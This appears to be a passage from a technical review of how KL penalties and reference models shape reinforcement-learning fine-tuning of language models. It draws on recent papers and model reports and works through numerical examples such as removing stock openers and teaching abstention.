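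In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then continued from its best checkpoint with a penalty toward the original base model. Performance deteriorated rapidly. By that point the penalty applied to everything the policy had learned, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a base reference from the start. It does fit Liu and colleagues' suspicion that a reference has to resemble the model in training.

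Another option is to use several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum when the objective contains a weighted sum of KL penalties. It is the same as for a single reference that combines the others by a weighted geometric mean. For an SFT model with weight a and a base model with weight 1 − a,

combined(y | x) ∝ SFT(y | x)^a · base(y | x)^(1 − a)

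The combined model's log-odds between two responses are therefore the weighted average of the two models' log-odds. With equal weights, the two examples give the following results.

| Behavior | SFT model | Base model | Combined reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Great question!" | 98% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Stops after the answer | 99% | 5% | 70% |

The combination removes most of the unwanted habit but also loses almost a third of the useful one. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a response stays rare if either model almost never gives it. For example, if an SFT model that abstains 0.1% of the time is combined with a model that abstains half the time, the resulting reference abstains 3% of the time. Averaging the probabilities would give 25%. An earlier approximation to the same problem used a harmonic mean, which gives the lower probability even more influence.

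The analysis is theoretical. Each extra reference must also score every response, which increases the compute needed for training. The ideal additional reference would share the SFT model's conventions but not its flaws, but a developer who had such a model could use it as the only reference.

### Refreshing the reference during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. Each step away from the latest copy incurs only a small KL penalty, and the distance the policy can move from the SFT model no longer has a fixed limit.

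If training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the reference model, every round adds (r(g) − r(f))/β to the log-odds of the good response g against the flawed response f. After n rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with β divided by n. For example, suppose the SFT model abstains 0.1% of the time, abstaining earns 0.1 more reward than answering, and β is 0.1. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy abstains 0.27% of the time. With a reference that is replaced after every round, the log-odds rise by 1 per round, so the policy abstains about half the time after seven rounds and 99.4% of the time after twelve.

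By the same arithmetic, repeated refreshing also amplifies errors in the reward, such as a slight preference for padded answers. Refreshing also removes the limit on total divergence that Aouad and colleagues recommend. It is safer if the developer also collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses. Refreshing doesn't correct a habit that the reward ignores, because each round adds zero to the log-odds.

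*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) makes the change gradual by using a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, and cites two alignment methods from 2024 that did something similar. In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues reset the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps, and all three schedules reached higher accuracy on mathematics than a fixed reference. But their method uses the reference differently from a KL penalty, so this is only indirect support. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization* compared fixed and moving references directly, with mixed results.

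A KL penalty can stabilize training even when no SFT model is involved. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with GRPO and used the version of the policy that generated the current batch of responses as the reference. Training was stable with a β of 0.04. Without the penalty, the error rate rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a response and was rarely earned.

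### Where developers still use the penalty

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically keep the KL term when the reward is a learned model. They often weaken or drop it for checkable tasks. Huang and colleagues give a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025.

The technical reports *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), all on open-weight models, show how the choice can vary between stages of one training process. The table also includes InstructGPT for comparison.

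| Model and stage | Reward | KL term |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Model of human preferences | Toward the SFT model, β = 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, combined stage | Programmed rules for reasoning and agent tasks; a model applying written criteria for general tasks | Toward a reference policy, with a strength that varies by domain |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | Right-or-wrong verdicts on mathematics, science and code | None |
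| DeepSeek-V4, final stage | None | Toward more than ten specialist models |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in some domains, such as mathematics. *GLM-5* dropped the penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. The open-source training code from Lambert's group still uses a fixed β of 0.05. Current closed models may handle the penalty differently.

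Developers who drop the penalty usually restrain training in another way. Lambert explains that agents using tools over many turns tend to fail because the policy being updated has drifted from the one that generated the data. In his group's experiments, instability grew once conversations passed 10 assistant turns and did not appear below 5. *GLM-5* ignores any token whose probabilities in the generation and training software differ by more than a factor of two. Such rules control the size and reliability of each update, but they don't pull the policy back toward the SFT model.

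The final stage of training can again pull a model toward earlier models. The last stage in *GLM-5* uses checkpoints from previous stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages have damaged. The signal for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the policy's, which is the per-token KL penalty with its sign reversed and the teacher as the reference. If the teacher for a given prompt still has a flaw that a later stage corrected, the final stage could bring that flaw back.

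*DeepSeek-V4* merges its specialists by minimizing a weighted sum of KL(policy || specialist), with no reward. By the formula for several references, the ideal result for fixed weights is a geometric mean of the specialists. A habit they all share would survive in full, but a habit of only one specialist would be diluted unless that specialist had most of the weight. Flaws are best corrected before the merger, when each specialist goes through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

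Dropping the penalty has drawbacks. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces and compared a β of 0.005 with a β of zero for its 7-billion-parameter models. Without the penalty, the policy's actions became much less varied. Offline test scores also became less predictive of how well the agents completed real tasks, which makes it harder to choose a checkpoint.

### An error in how some code computed the penalty

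GRPO usually puts the KL term directly in the loss and estimates it for each sampled token as

ρ − ln ρ − 1

where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The average of this estimate is the correct divergence, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* points out that its gradient is wrong. When the policy has made a token much rarer than it is in the reference, the gradient pushes that token back up with a weight that has no upper limit.

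Suppose the policy has reduced the probability of "Great question!" from 98% to 1%. When it samples that opener, the faulty gradient pushes the probability back up with a weight of ρ − 1, or 97, instead of the correct ln 98, or about 4.6. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the faulty gradient is the gradient of KL(reference || policy), whereas the intended penalty is KL(policy || reference).

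This matters for inherited flaws because the two directions have different optima. With the intended penalty, a flaw's share falls exponentially as its reward disadvantage grows. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the solution for the opposite direction, in which a common flaw that clearly lowers the reward keeps a share of roughly β times its original share, divided by its reward disadvantage. If the SFT model names a year 99% of the time and naming one scores 0.8 less than abstaining, the optimal policies still name a year this often:

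| β | Intended penalty | Opposite KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.02 | Almost 0 | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | Almost 0 | 0.12% |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* restores the intended gradient by multiplying the KL estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, then differentiating the whole product. If a model retains more of a flaw than it would at the optimum, its developer should check which estimator the code uses before lowering β.

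### Why a policy stays near its start without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) show in *RL's Razor* that a policy can keep much of what it inherited from the SFT model even without a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal, particularly when the new task was mathematics.

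The amount of forgetting followed KL(starting model || trained model), measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy sampling. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of responses the model already gives, while SFT trains it to imitate text from other sources. They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference instead. A method that sampled from the policy but reinforced only correct responses behaved much like GRPO, and a method that used other models' wrong answers behaved like SFT.

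They also prove a result for an idealized case with a right-or-wrong reward and a set of possible policies that satisfies certain conditions. In that case, training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always earn the reward. This policy keeps any habit that the reward ignores, so an SFT model that opens 98% of its answers with "Great question!" would still do so after training with β set to zero.

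Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and long runs can drift. Lambert shows a run of OLMo 2 7B with no KL penalty in which the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses. An unrewarded habit might weaken or strengthen in such a run. A developer who wants to remove the habit has to penalize it in the reward or remove it from the demonstrations.

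The results also suggest how to write corrective demonstrations. In the experiment with digits, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels closest to what the model already predicted. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to add abstentions with little damage could therefore keep the model's own correct answers and replace only the wrong ones.

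The evidence comes from fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the pattern at the largest scales is unknown. They also measure forgetting by accuracy on standard tests, which is a poor guide to changes in tone or stock phrases.

### Instability that a penalty only delayed

Training can become unstable even when the policy stays near its starting model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL term, until its score on a set of competition problems began to fall while its reward on the training problems was still rising. A program checked the answers on both sets, so errors in a reward model can't explain the gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy had settled on solution patterns that worked on the training problems but generalized poorly.

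They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference and resumed training with penalties of different strengths. A β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. At a β of 1, the model was stable but stopped improving. The penalty strongly reduced KL(policy || reference) but reduced KL(reference || policy) much less, a sign that the policy was still dropping solutions that the reference often gave. Results were similar with another estimator of the penalty.

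In this setting, the usual penalties did little more than delay the problem, so there is less reason to keep them on tasks whose answers can be checked. The experiment doesn't show the same for a penalty toward an SFT model when the reward is learned, where the danger is that the policy will exploit the reward model.

As a replacement, Huang and colleagues add one correct response from the reference to each group that the policy samples, and change the update to treat the responses as coming from a mixture of policy and reference. After 200 further training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and for Qwen3 8B Base from 37.0% to 48.1%. The added responses kept training stable, and the changed update accounted for much of the further gain. The method requires extra sampling because the reference has to keep generating responses until one is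 correct. In one of the three comparisons, scores on general tests fell by one or two points.

The same method could help with abstention if each group included a written "I don't know", as in the experiment proposed earlier. But Huang and colleagues take the added response from the reference model and require only that it be correct, so it may carry over that model's tone and frequent phrases.

To improve style, *GLM-5* includes responses by expert human writers in its general training stage, because optimizing only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. It is hard to judge how well this works without a comparison run that leaves out the human responses.

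### Making chosen changes cheap

A penalty could also be small for changes the developer wants and large for others. The simplest version gives abstentions a discount of k nats. In the log-odds identity, the discount adds k to the log-odds of abstaining:

ln[optimum(g) / optimum(f)] = ln[reference(g) / reference(f)] + k + (r(g) − r(f)) / β

A reward bonus of βk for abstaining would have exactly the same effect, as would a reference whose odds of abstaining were e^k times as high. For example, raising the SFT model's abstention rate from 0.1% to 5% corresponds to a discount of 4.0 nats, or a bonus of 0.40 at a β of 0.1. Better demonstrations or a different reward could therefore achieve the same optimum as a flat discount, with the same risk of needless refusals. Better demonstrations also have the advantage that the policy produces abstentions from the start.

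A more useful reduction in the penalty would depend on whether the model can reliably answer the question. Training code already samples several responses to each question, so it could remove the penalty for abstaining when the answers disagree. For example, abstaining would carry no penalty if 16 responses about the poet named 12 different years, but the full penalty would apply if all 16 gave 1809 for Darwin. This method would fail for errors that the model makes consistently, such as popular misconceptions.

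Several methods make the penalty selective in other ways. Slocum and colleagues penalize unlikely text and loss of variety separately, and Xiao and colleagues apply the reference model only to responses to which that model assigns low probability. Neither method takes the model's knowledge into account.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* replaces the KL term with a correction that applies only when something has gone wrong.

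1. The policy writes a response.
2. The reference model reads it, along with the question, and returns a version with as few changes as possible.
3. If the new version earns a higher reward, the policy trains to produce it. Otherwise the training code discards it.

The experiments trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on general prompts, with a learned reward model, and on programming problems, with tests as the reward. Under a fixed KL penalty, the reward leveled off early. With no constraint, it rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, it kept rising while the policy moved steadily further from the reference. On four coding benchmarks with a different small model, the method scored on average about 31% higher, in relative terms, than DAPO.

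A response that the refiner leaves unchanged incurs no penalty, so a policy that had learned to abstain, or to skip "Great question!", could do so freely. But the refiner would also tend to leave the flawed versions alone. It is the reference model with a new prompt, so it also lacks the poet's birth year and would probably leave 1874 unchanged. It would tend to keep the stock opener too, because the phrase is coherent English. The method removes the penalty for correcting these flaws, but any incentive to correct them has to come from the reward. The experiments measured reward, divergence and coding accuracy, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would abstain more often or use fewer stock phrases.
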